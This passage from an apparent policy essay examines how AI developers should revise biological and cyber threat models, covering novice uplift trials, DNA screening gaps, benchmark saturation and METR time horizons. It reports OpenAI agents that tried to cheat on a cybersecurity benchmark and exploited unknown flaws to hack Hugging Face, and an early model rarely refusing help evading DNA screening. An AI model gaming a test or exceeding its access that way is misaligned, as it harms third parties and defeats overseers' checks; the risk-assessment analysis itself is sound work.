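The trial also supports caution about written and computer-based tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares uplift studies and reports that those novices also used models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4. A difference in model generation therefore can't explain the gap between the computer and laboratory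 results.

It is much harder to infer that laboratory work will keep stopping novices as models improve. The inference depends on why the participants failed. In the DNA assembly task, the original researchers recorded that 56 members of the AI group had requested the right materials but only 12 produced the right result, so lack of practical skill seemed to be the main obstacle. A later analysis of the participants' transcripts and notebooks changed that explanation.

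In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) checked what participants had used in their last attempt. Only 29 had followed a plan that could have worked. Up to 41 per cent of them succeeded (12 of 29), compared with 21 per cent on the original count (12 of 56). The AI models had often given wrong advice at the planning stage, but models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes.

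The 29 may have been more capable than the others, so better advice would not necessarily have brought everyone up to 41 per cent. But the reanalysis suggests that the null result had at least two causes. People's lack of manual skill changes slowly, whereas a model's planning errors can disappear with the next release. A developer that recorded only that "novices fail in the laboratory" would not know that part of its evidence could soon be out of date.

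Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that inexperience is a weak defence because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. They draw on their own and their colleagues' years in laboratories, which is useful evidence of what the skills involve but can't replace a trial. Both articles come from SecureBio, so they are not fully independent of each other.

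The trial is also weak evidence of the total risk from a determined attacker. Hong and colleagues supplied the equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. But a real attacker could take longer than eight weeks and might learn to use AI better than the participants, 40 per cent of whom never gave a model an image. Hong and colleagues advised against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. They also did not test trained biologists, who may benefit from AI in quite different ways.

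### The wait for a newer trial

Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with newer models by early December 2026. The September review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) still used the mid-2025 trial as its evidence on novices in the laboratory.

The most similar later studies did not include laboratory work. For Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, using either the company's new Beam model or an existing model, Kimi K3. Experts scored the plans, but nobody tried them out. Reflection says its own laboratory trials, for more capable models, are at an early stage.

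A study of software work suggests a faster way to measure change. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to use Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took the others eight. A biological trial could use the same design and give one group a mid-2025 model to measure directly what later models have added, but only if developers kept the old model available.

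The essay for METR proposes running in-depth trials about every six months and written tests for the releases in between. If publication again took six months, the latest published data would always be between six and 12 months old. Developers could shorten this delay by getting results before publication, as the DNA suppliers did. The main obstacle is finding people who can run such trials. The first one took four people more than a year, although its cost of $1.9 million was similar to that of some written tests. Adding another AI model to a trial costs comparatively little.

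The proposal also assumes that a developer can tighten its safeguards if a trial reveals a problem after release. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download can't do this, so it would need to have the trial done before release.

### From a finding to a revised threat model

Some findings require only a fix to the AI model. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release and found that an early version, with the external filters off, rarely refused requests for help with evading DNA screening. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) records that SecureBio told OpenAI on 30 October and received an updated version on 6 November, which refused every such request. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout. OpenAI's threat model could stay the same because somebody had already thought of this misuse and Astra was supposed to refuse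 such requests.

The failure of DNA screening differed from Astra's because the repair did not make the old assumption true again. Astra's repair did, since the model now refuses as intended. The screening patches catch variants that still have something in common with known proteins, but future design tools may produce dangerous proteins with much less in common. Tessa Alexanian, one of the researchers, told Microsoft Research that she felt "the clock is ticking" on this approach.

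A developer that treats every finding as a flaw to repair will close the case once the patch works. To avoid this, it has to link each finding to a particular assumption and then decide which test should change.

| Finding | Assumption it bears on | What to do with the assumption | What to do with the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early Astra version rarely refused | The model refuses to help evade screening | Keep it | Repeat the same test on every release candidate |
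| Screening missed AI-designed variants | A dangerous order resembles a known one | Replace it | Test screening again whenever design tools improve |
| AI did not help novices finish the core tasks | Laboratory work stops most novices | Keep it for mid-2025 models, with an expiry date | Run a new trial with current models |
| Wrong advice caused some of the failures | Lack of manual skill is the main obstacle | Split it into planning and manual skill | Test planning on every new model, and manual work less often |

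In the January example, the assumption "suppliers screen orders" was poorly worded, because it would have remained true throughout the Microsoft study even while the defence was failing. The developer could replace it with separate statements that suppliers screen orders, that their software recognises redesigned proteins, and that they have installed the latest updates. An audit could establish whether suppliers screen orders and have installed the updates, but only another red-team exercise could establish whether the software recognises redesigned proteins.

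The record should also give the date, the versions tested and the strength of the evidence. A reviewer a year later would then see that the novice trial's result applies to mid-2025 models and has a wide margin of error, and would not mistake it for a general finding about AI. The original observations are worth keeping too, because Rodriguez and colleagues had to go back to the transcripts and notebooks to correct the explanation.

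The last step is to change the tests. After the reanalysis, it would make sense for the developer in the example to add a planning test, because better planning may now help novices more than the trial suggested. That test could trigger the uplift study even when the score on the written questions is low.

### Why a briefed red team tends to confirm its brief

Companies usually give red teams a scenario based on the existing threat model, which makes the work manageable but limits what the team can discover. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) reports that the Forum's members fully agree only on measuring help to low-skilled actors, although several also have thresholds for experts. A team briefed on novices will recruit novices, give them tasks suited to novices and count their successes. If the greater danger has shifted to trained scientists, the team may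 miss it even if it does its work well.

A clean result may then look like support for the whole threat model. Suppose there is a probability m that the threat model leaves out a serious route to harm, and a probability d that the red team would find such a route if it existed. If the team finds nothing, the probability that a route is missing becomes

m(1 − d)/(1 − md).

Suppose the probability that the threat model is missing a route, m, is 40 per cent. A team that looks only at listed routes has no chance of finding a missing one, so d is zero and the probability stays at 40 per cent. If a team that is free to look elsewhere has an even chance of finding a missing route and finds none, the probability would fall to 25 per cent. The first team's result is still good evidence about the routes it tested.

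Horvitz's question shows what an open-ended brief can add. A team asked to get past a chat assistant's refusals would have had little reason to examine suppliers' software, which belongs to other companies. OpenAI has also begun to look for unexpected abilities in its models. It tests whether a model can invent new methods in computational biology because, the company says, scientific creativity could open dangerous lines of research "that are hard to anticipate" (quoted in Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). But this test uses a fixed set of tasks, so people still have to think of the misuse themselves.

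Outside testers also help because they didn't write the threat model and have less to lose if it is wrong. They may have different expertise too, as Rodriguez and colleagues did when they noticed that many participants recorded as choosing the right materials later used the wrong ones. However, an outside team given the company's scenario along with access to the AI model may repeat the company's assumptions.

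Open-ended work may produce nothing for months, its results are hard to compare from year to year, and in biology it can create dangerous information that somebody then has to protect. A developer could divide the work by letting a small team explore first and showing it the threat model only afterwards. The order matters because people can't forget a list of expected dangers once they have read it. After seeing the threat model, the team would compare the routes it found with the company's list and send any missing ones straight to the people who maintain the model.

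## Cyber risk models with tracked assumptions

A newly discovered route to harm changes only some parts of a threat model. Analysts can find those parts more easily if they have recorded each assumption separately, with a number and the evidence for it. Researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, with co-authors from RAND, Cisco and elsewhere, built nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks this way and published the results in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025). Some of the models' assumptions failed within months of publication.

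### From an attack to an expected loss

The researchers followed six steps, which they describe in general terms in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*:

1. They choose attack scenarios. Their categories of attacker, target and method allowed 560 combinations, which they narrowed to nine by favouring attacks that are common, realistic and likely to benefit from AI.
2. They break each scenario into four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does.
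3. They estimate these quantities for attackers who get no real help from AI.
4. They choose key risk indicators, which are measurable quantities, such as benchmark scores, that help to estimate the risk.
5. Experts estimate how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI model with a given score.
6. A simulation combines the estimates into an expected yearly loss in dollars.

The nine scenarios range from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to government spies stealing data. Two concern ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, one against small companies and the other against large ones.

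To estimate the chance of success, the researchers divide an attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 tactics that attackers use. They assume that each step either succeeds or fails and that the attacker needs all of them. The expected yearly loss is then

N × A × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) × D,

where N is the number of attackers, A is the number of attempts each makes and D is the damage per successful attack. Each p is the chance that a step succeeds if the previous ones have. The researchers did not ask how AI would affect steps that already succeeded at least 85 per cent of the time, because AI could increase the expected loss through such a step by at most 18 per cent (1/0.85 = 1.18).

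The estimates without AI came from crime statistics, case studies and expert review. To test the review, the researchers secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer.

Suppose 50 criminal groups each attack 20 companies a year. Each attack has a 20 per cent chance of breaking in, then a 50 per cent chance of spreading through the network, then a 50 per cent chance of locking the files. On average, 5 per cent of the 1,000 attacks succeed. If each success causes a loss of $200,000, the expected loss is $10 million a year.

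A new AI model then raises the best benchmark score from 40 to 60 per cent. Experts had estimated that 30 per cent of break-in attempts would succeed if attackers had such a model, so the overall success rate rises to 7.5 per cent and the expected loss to $15 million. The whole increase comes from the 30 per cent estimate, so anyone who doubts the result knows to question that estimate.

### Benchmarks as key risk indicators

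Murray and colleagues considered 24 cybersecurity benchmarks and chose two. They wanted realistic tasks that they could rank by difficulty, and on which the best AI models still scored well below the maximum. They also wanted fixed scoring rules, because scores assigned by another AI system can shift when that system changes.

Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench tests whether an AI agent can find, exploit or repair 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Neither benchmark measures the ability to deceive people, even though one of the nine scenarios depends on fraudulent emails. For steps that involve deception, the experts had to guess what success at technical tasks implied about other skills.

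The experts imagined an AI model that could reliably solve tasks up to a certain difficulty, then estimated, for example, how often a criminal group using it would break in. They did this for five tasks of increasing difficulty on each benchmark. When a new AI model comes out, an analyst can use its benchmark score to find the matching estimates without convening the experts again. In this respect the estimates work like the conditional forecasts in the 2025 biorisk survey.

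Even so, the procedure takes a lot of work. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts and asked the nine who took part about only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. That scenario needed 50 estimates from each expert in each of two rounds, or 900 in total. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model play five kinds of expert, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

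For each quantity, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay within that range. The simulation picks an expert at random, draws a value for every quantity from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values together. It repeats this many times to produce a spread of possible losses. Using one expert at a time preserves the differences between generally optimistic and generally pessimistic experts.

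### What the models found

With the best AI available in October 2025, the expected loss rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for fraudulent emails. The expected loss was higher still with a hypothetical AI model that could solve every task on both benchmarks. In some scenarios the increase came mainly from more attacks, and in others from attacks that were more likely to succeed or more damaging.

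In the other two scenarios, espionage by governments and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce the expected loss. The simulated experts thought that the AI tools of the time might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall came from how they expressed uncertainty. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the average of the fitted range is

(a + 4m + b)/6,

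where a is the low end, m is the best guess and b is the high end. Suppose the range without AI runs from 10 to 90 attackers with a best guess of 20, giving an average of 30. If a simulated expert keeps the best guess but narrows the range to between 10 and 30, the average falls to 20. AI then appears to have removed a third of the attackers, although nobody lowered the best guess.

For ransomware against small companies, the researchers could compare human and simulated experts directly. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but their estimates of other quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. Because these differences multiply, the two groups' estimates of the total increase in risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. Given such large disagreement, Murray and colleagues sensibly advised against using the exact figures for decisions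 and thought the models more useful for deciding which risks to address first.

### When the indicator reaches its ceiling

The researchers based their "state of the art" results on Claude Sonnet 4.5's Cybench score of 55 per cent. *Section 3*, which contains notes on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, lists later scores of 89 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, 96 for Sonnet 4.6, and 100 for both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic used 35 of Cybench's 40 puzzles. According to AI World, the company had already described Cybench as saturated when it released Opus 4.6, before Mythos Preview. A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between models.

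By April 2026, six months after the researchers ran their final simulations, AI had reached the top Cybench level that they had treated as hypothetical. Every stronger AI model since then would get the same score, and so the same risk estimate. Suppose that in the invented example a perfect score corresponds to a 40 per cent chance of breaking in and an expected loss of $20 million. If a later AI model raised the true chance to 80 per cent, the expected loss would be $40 million, but the risk model would still estimate $20 million.

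Saturated benchmarks can also mislead people who compare AI models directly. Epoch AI found that the April version of Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits for software flaws. The difference was hard to see at first because many of the benchmarks people initially used to compare the two were close to saturated. Newer benchmarks that were further from saturation, such as ExploitBench, showed it.

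The researchers used the best score for finding flaws in *BountyBench* (2025), which was 12.5 per cent. The best scores for exploiting and repairing flaws were higher, at 67.5 and 90 per cent. The 12.5 per cent figure may therefore understate the help available to a criminal who already knows of a flaw and needs to exploit it.

One indicator could no longer register improvement, and the other, BountyBench, had no recent measurements. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BountyBench* database still covered only ten agents in July 2026, and nobody appears to have published results for the leading models of late 2026.

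An indicator can look stable because nobody updates it. In April 2026, TakeoverBench, a public website that tracks dangerous AI abilities, still listed 55 per cent as the best Cybench score and showed the figure as unchanged for six months. Anthropic reported a perfect score for Mythos Preview that month.

A simple precaution is to start looking for a replacement benchmark before the best score reaches the maximum, for example when it passes 80 per cent. Opus 4.5 would have triggered this search with its score of 89 per cent, but Opus 4.6 then reached the maximum. That leaves little time to choose a new benchmark and ask experts what its scores imply, which can take each expert up to a month of part-time work for a single scenario.

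The replacement may not last long either. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that tests meant to stay difficult for years are "saturated in months".

Tests that simulate longer attacks could stay useful for longer and would resemble the modelled scenarios more closely. The UK AI Security Institute's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two such tests, a 32-step attack on a company network and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The seven AI models it tested performed better the more computing power they received, with no sign of levelling off.

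A score from such a test therefore means little without the computing budget used to get it. Testers used to assume that a larger budget would rarely change the result. UK AISI found that this assumption began to fail in November 2025, when recent models could make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger. An analyst who recorded only the score would miss this change in how to interpret it.

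### Attackers and defences the models left out

An attack that matches none of the scenarios is another sign that the set is out of date. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face matches none of them, because the attackers in all nine are people using AI, and no human directed OpenAI's agents to carry it out. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the agents were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark and exploited at least three previously unknown flaws.

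*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges this gap. It mentions AI-driven worms, which spread from computer to computer by themselves, and AI agents as possible attackers. The researchers left both out because they expected such novel threats to make up a fairly small part of the risk over the next 12 months. The Hugging Face incident came seven months later. It was a good reason to reopen the assumption, though a single incident can't show that the omitted threats made up a large part of the risk.

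For *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, the Centre for the Governance of AI asked a small group of experts to suppose that AI capable of creating such worms was widely available. Under that assumption, their median estimate of yearly damage from worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

Risk modellers have a standard way to allow for routes they haven't thought of. They add a "leak", a small probability L that an attack succeeds by some other route. If the listed route succeeds with probability P, the total becomes

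1 − (1 − P)(1 − L).

In the invented example, P is 7.5 per cent after AI improves. Adding a leak of 1 per cent raises the total to 8.4 per cent and the expected loss from $15 million to about $17 million. The researchers set the leak to zero for simplicity. Any other value would have been a guess, but reviewers could then have raised it when unfamiliar attacks began to succeed. A leak covers only new routes for the attackers already in the scenario, so an AI agent acting on its own needs a new scenario.

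Evidence from real attacks can also undermine a risk model's categories. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, applied the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue to actual cases of AI misuse and questioned the traditional assumption that an attacker's technical sophistication is a good guide to the danger they pose. The nine scenarios sort attackers on a scale from amateurs to the most capable states, so this finding is a reason to check whether the scale still works.

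Two assumptions about defences could instead make the estimates too high if they are wrong. The researchers assumed that attackers could get past an AI model's safeguards. They also left out defenders' responses, reasoning that attackers would probably adopt AI faster. If only half of the attempts in the invented example had full access to the new AI model, the expected loss would be $12.5 million instead of $15 million. If companies also redesigned their networks so that intruders spread only 25 per cent of the time, it would fall to $6.25 million, less than the expected loss before AI improved.

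Overestimates can direct money to the wrong defence. Criminals also change their methods for their own reasons. Murray and colleagues cite the ransomware group Cl0p, which is known for both stealing and locking victims' files but increasingly just steals them. A company that still treated file-locking as an essential step of an attack might concentrate on backups, which don't stop anyone from publishing stolen data.

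Sometimes a failed prediction is the only sign that a risk model needs review. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures barely move, the researchers want its estimates and structure reviewed. They made one prediction that outsiders could check, which is that once AI masters BountyBench, each criminal who both steals and locks files should carry out substantially more attacks, enough for companies that track cybercrime to notice. Testing this requires current BountyBench scores. Even with them, the effect of AI would be hard to isolate because AI and crime are changing at the same time.

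### A register of assumptions

These signs are useful only if somebody can connect them to the right part of the risk model. In their September 2026 workshop report, Jackson and colleagues proposed tracking the assumptions behind every parameter, the evidence for them, and the modellers' confidence in them. Maintainers could then see which assumptions new information was most likely to have overturned. Part of the register for the invented example might look like this.

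| Assumption | Evidence | Confidence | What to watch | When to reopen it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group attacks 20 companies a year | Police and industry data, two years old | Low | Threat intelligence reports | The reported number doubles |
| A benchmark score of 60 means a 30 per cent chance of breaking in | Estimates from nine experts | Medium | New scores; trials with human participants | The best score passes 80, or a trial disagrees |
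| Half of intruders can spread through the network | Past incidents | Medium | Security research | A better defence becomes common |
| Attackers can get past AI safeguards | Red-team results | High | Developers' usage logs | Safeguards hold in repeated tests |
| People direct every attack | Past incidents | High | Incident databases | One confirmed exception |

The last column goes beyond the workshop's proposal. Without that column, people may notice a change but still argue about whether it matters, especially when reopening the assumption would be expensive or embarrassing. The final row shows why the register should include even assumptions held with high confidence. Before July 2026, few people would have thought it worth writing down that a person directs every attack.

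A large risk model can have too many assumptions for analysts to revise the model each time one changes. Suppose it has 50, and each has a 1 per cent chance of becoming false in any month. On average, one becomes false every two months, so a yearly review would find about six false assumptions, though most of these might matter little.

In the formula for expected loss, doubling any one quantity doubles the loss, so maintainers should watch most closely the quantities that could change by a large factor. The success rate of a step that already works 90 per cent of the time can't rise much, whereas the number of attackers could grow tenfold. Jackson and colleagues similarly suggest testing how much the final result changes when each input changes. An error in an input matters less if a large change in that input barely affects the result.

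The AI industry broadly supports recording and revising assumptions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) advises companies to state the key assumptions in their cyber threat models and update them continuously, using threat intelligence, capability assessments, security research and incident reports. It doesn't suggest an interval or a list of events that should prompt an update, so a company could agree with the advice and still have no point at which an update is overdue.

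### Whether evidence can replace the calendar

Workshop participants did not agree on how often to update the models, but most wanted new evidence to prompt updates, not just fixed dates. Jackson and colleagues list new AI models, unfamiliar attacks, results from a new capability test, and the failure of a core assumption as possible triggers. They argue that updating only on fixed dates risks too few updates when things change quickly and wasted effort when little has changed.

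The events of 2026 support the first half of this argument. A yearly review of the nine cyber models would have come due in December, eight months after Mythos Preview's perfect Cybench score and five months after the Hugging Face incident. With reviews every six months, the interval the EU code sets for reports on individual AI models, reviewers would have caught the Cybench problem in June but would not have picked up the incident until December. Someone watching for either event could have acted within days.

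Whether a review wastes effort depends on what it involves. Experts are scarce, and asking nine of them for 900 estimates when nothing has changed would be a poor use of their time, but checking whether the best Cybench score has changed takes a few minutes.

However, a trigger is useful only if someone responds to it. Anthropic published the perfect Cybench score in April, and the Hugging Face incident was public by late July. In September, Jackson and colleagues still described Cybench and BountyBench as the primary indicators for the nine models. SaferAI may have been working on replacements, but no rule required it to publish one by a certain date. Responding to such events requires access to information, a mandate to act and money.

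The relevant information is hard to get because different organisations hold it. AI developers have the logs that show how criminals use their models. Security companies see attacks on their customers, and many victims say nothing to protect their reputations. An outside group that maintains a risk model may see only benchmark scores and news reports, which cover just part of the register.

Workshop participants suggested an independent body to which companies could report problems. Their model was NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which was set up because companies hesitated to share data directly with regulators. Participants also wanted legal protection for organisations that disclose a risk before anyone has fixed it. Without that protection, the company with the best evidence that an assumption has failed may also have the most reason to withhold it.

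Reviews need a mandate because the person who notices a change may not have the authority to reopen the risk model. Some participants thought AI developers should produce at least the basic risk models, and outside evaluators should be able to challenge or extend them with independent information. Participants also warned against letting one organisation both help a developer and later audit its work. A developer that could overrule every trigger would have the same conflict of interest as one that decides whether its own framework is still adequate.

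Money may be the hardest of the three to secure. Participants worried that both risk modelling and AI testing had too few resources to keep up with new risks. Updating a risk model whenever the evidence changes can also cost more in a busy year than an annual review, and nobody can budget for it precisely. A register reduces the cost by showing which estimates to redo. If Cybench stops being informative, the experts need to reconsider only the estimates that depend on it, not those based on BountyBench.

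Fixed review dates still have an advantage over triggers, because a trigger may not go off either because nothing has changed or because nobody was watching. A short quarterly review could tell these apart without repeating the expert estimates. The reviewer would check when somebody last consulted each source in the register and whether that source was up to date. In April 2026, such a check would have found a public tracker that had shown the same Cybench score for six months.

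## Keeping assessments comparable when the method changes

When a developer replaces a saturated benchmark or adds an attacker it had overlooked, its assessment becomes more accurate, but the new result can't be compared directly with the old one.

Suppose the old threat model covers only novices, who make 200 attempts a year to cause serious harm. With the old AI model, 0.1 per cent of attempts succeed, so the developer expects 0.2 harmful events a year. With the new AI model, 0.3 per cent succeed, so the developer expects 0.6. The developer then revises the threat model to include 20 attempts a year by skilled groups. With the old AI model, 2 per cent of these succeed, which adds 0.4 events a year. With the new one, 3 per cent succeed, which adds 0.6.

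| Expected events a year | Old AI model | New AI model | Effect of the new AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old threat model (novices only) | 0.2 | 0.6 | Threefold rise |
| Revised threat model (novices and skilled groups) | 0.6 | 1.2 | Twofold rise |

The new AI model tripled the risk on the old basis and doubled it on the new basis. If the developer publishes one figure from before the revision and one from after it, it will report a rise from 0.2 to 1.2, and readers may conclude that the new model is six times as dangerous as the old one. Part of that rise comes only from counting the skilled groups.

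The total risk may still have risen sixfold. If the skilled groups became active only this year, the developer's estimate of 0.2 was fair at the time, and two changes have raised the risk since. If they were active all along, last year's figure should have been 0.6, and the risk has only doubled. The published figures would be the same in both cases, so the developer has to state which one applies.

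The example supports a rule that when a threat model changes, evaluators should assess both the old and the new AI model at least once under each threat model. Three of these four assessments are enough for one fair comparison. The fourth shows whether the conclusion depends on the threat model, and makes it harder for a company to publish only the more flattering comparison. A company that wanted its new AI model to look safer could quote the twofold rise instead of the threefold one, although AI adds more events under the revised threat model (0.6 a year) than under the old one (0.4).

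### What a time horizon measures

METR faced this problem in January 2026, when it revised its widely shared measure of AI agents' capabilities. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. An agent with a two-hour horizon usually works several times faster than the human expert, so the horizon measures how difficult a task the agent can manage, not how long it can run.

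The tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI agent several times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is eight hours and β is 1, the agent should succeed at 80 per cent of two-hour tasks, half of eight-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 32-hour tasks.

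A time horizon is relevant to some threat models because they depend on how much difficult work an AI agent can do alone, but it is not an estimate of risk. METR prioritizes evaluations that people use to assess the risks these threat models describe.

### What changed in January 2026

On 29 January, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which replaced the version from March 2025. The update added 73 tasks and removed 15, raising the total from 170 to 228. It also changed the definition or the estimated human completion time of 53 existing tasks. Most of the changed or removed tasks had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes that let an agent score well without doing the work. The number of tasks that take a human at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31.

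METR then re-scored 14 of the 33 AI models that had estimates under the old version. It left out the others because they were no longer available, would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools, or had been too far behind the leaders to affect the trend. These are some of the results, in minutes:

| AI model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
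| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Most of the new estimates lay within the old margins of error, but the changes would still have mattered to anyone who relied on the point estimates alone. If a developer had set a capability threshold at three hours, GPT-5 would have been below it in version 1.0 and above it in version 1.1, without any change to GPT-5. Comparisons between models also changed: the November 2023 edition of GPT-4 had a horizon 57 per cent longer than the March edition in version 1.0, but the two were almost equal in version 1.1.

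From the March 2023 edition of GPT-4 to GPT-5, the horizon grew about 26-fold in version 1.0 and 61-fold in version 1.1. Comparing GPT-4's version 1.0 figure with GPT-5's version 1.1 figure gives 40-fold, which doesn't measure growth under either version because it mixes the two.

The revision also made recent progress look faster. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, which raises the horizon's annual growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them. If so, part of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks.

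The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. However, METR had no new estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so it combined their old figures with new ones for later models, mixing two methods as the invented developer did. The estimates for both editions of GPT-4 fell sharply when METR re-scored them. If re-scoring would have lowered the estimates for the three earlier models too, the long-run trend would also have become steeper, but the combined series can't show whether that would have happened.

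### Changing the tasks and the software separately

METR also replaced the software that runs its tests. It moved from Vivaria, which it had built itself, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed and many other organisations use. Had METR changed the tasks and the software together and published only the final result, nobody could have separated the two effects. It therefore ran five AI models on the old tasks with both kinds of software, and three on the new tasks with both. For o3, these parallel runs fill all four cells:

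| o3's time horizon in minutes | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 94 | 78 |
| New tasks | 116 | 119 |

The new tasks raised o3's horizon by 23 per cent with the old software and by 53 per cent with the new software. The software change lowered the horizon by 17 per cent on the old tasks but raised it by 3 per cent on the new ones. The effect of each change therefore seems to depend on the other, although much of the difference may be chance. The estimate of 78 minutes, for example, had a 95 per cent confidence interval of 39 to 150 minutes.

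METR found that GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly better on the old tasks with the old software, probably because it suited them slightly better. On the new tasks, the three models it tested had almost the same time horizons with either software. METR could reasonably conclude that the new software accounted for only a small share of the revision, and that changes to the tasks and random variation accounted for most of it.

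### Near the ceiling

The new long tasks narrowed the uncertainty for a while. The upper end of the margin for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate in version 1.0 to 2.3 times in version 1.1. But METR (2026) already described the expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated in its progress report for February 2026.

Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave a range of 5.3 to 66 hours and warned against taking the estimate literally. The low end is about the same as the central estimate for its predecessor, Opus 4.5, so the measure could hardly distinguish a modest improvement from a tenfold one. Cotra, who works at METR, still concluded that AI was improving faster than expected. In January her median forecast for the best horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and by March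 the estimate for Opus 4.6 was half that.

Near the ceiling, the results also depend more on how analysts process the data. On 3 March, METR corrected a mistake in its calculations that had made the fitted curves too flat. The correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent and affected earlier ones less. In a later analysis, METR (2026) altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. The model's 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its success rate had risen. Without the occasional failures on easy tasks, the best-fitting curve was steeper and crossed the 50 per cent line sooner.

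The human times are uncertain as well. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks in version 1.1 and estimated the rest. Its analysis found that four-fifths of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. These errors probably lead METR to overestimate the time horizons of the strongest models.

In May, when METR published a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it added a notice to its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the result as "at least 16 hours" (with an error range of 8.5 to 55 hours) and notes that only five of the 228 tasks take a human that long.

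METR had to find other evidence for the next models. When it evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before release, METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1, an earlier Anthropic model, on tasks with checkable answers. It based this judgment mainly on information from Anthropic and on one task, speeding up the training of a small language model. Comparing a model directly with a recent one avoids the ceiling. But a single task is weak evidence, and it doesn't show where Mythos 5.2 falls on the scale METR used for GPT-4.

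On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's new measurements, which used much longer tasks, and warned that such capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

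The tasks changed between Mythos Preview's 16-hour figure and the 40-hour-week figure, so dividing the second by the first would not give a valid measure of progress. Doubling times are hard to compare too. In January, METR's figures were 4.3 months for models since 2023 and 2.9 months for models since 2024. A writer could present 3.6 months as either an acceleration or a slowdown, depending on which of these figures they compared it with.

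The November update also included open-ended tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models designed new evaluations and that METR's staff judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A threat model in which an AI agent plans a novel operation needs evidence from open-ended tasks like these, because a longer time horizon on checkable tasks doesn't show that an agent can do such planning.

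### Trends survive better than levels

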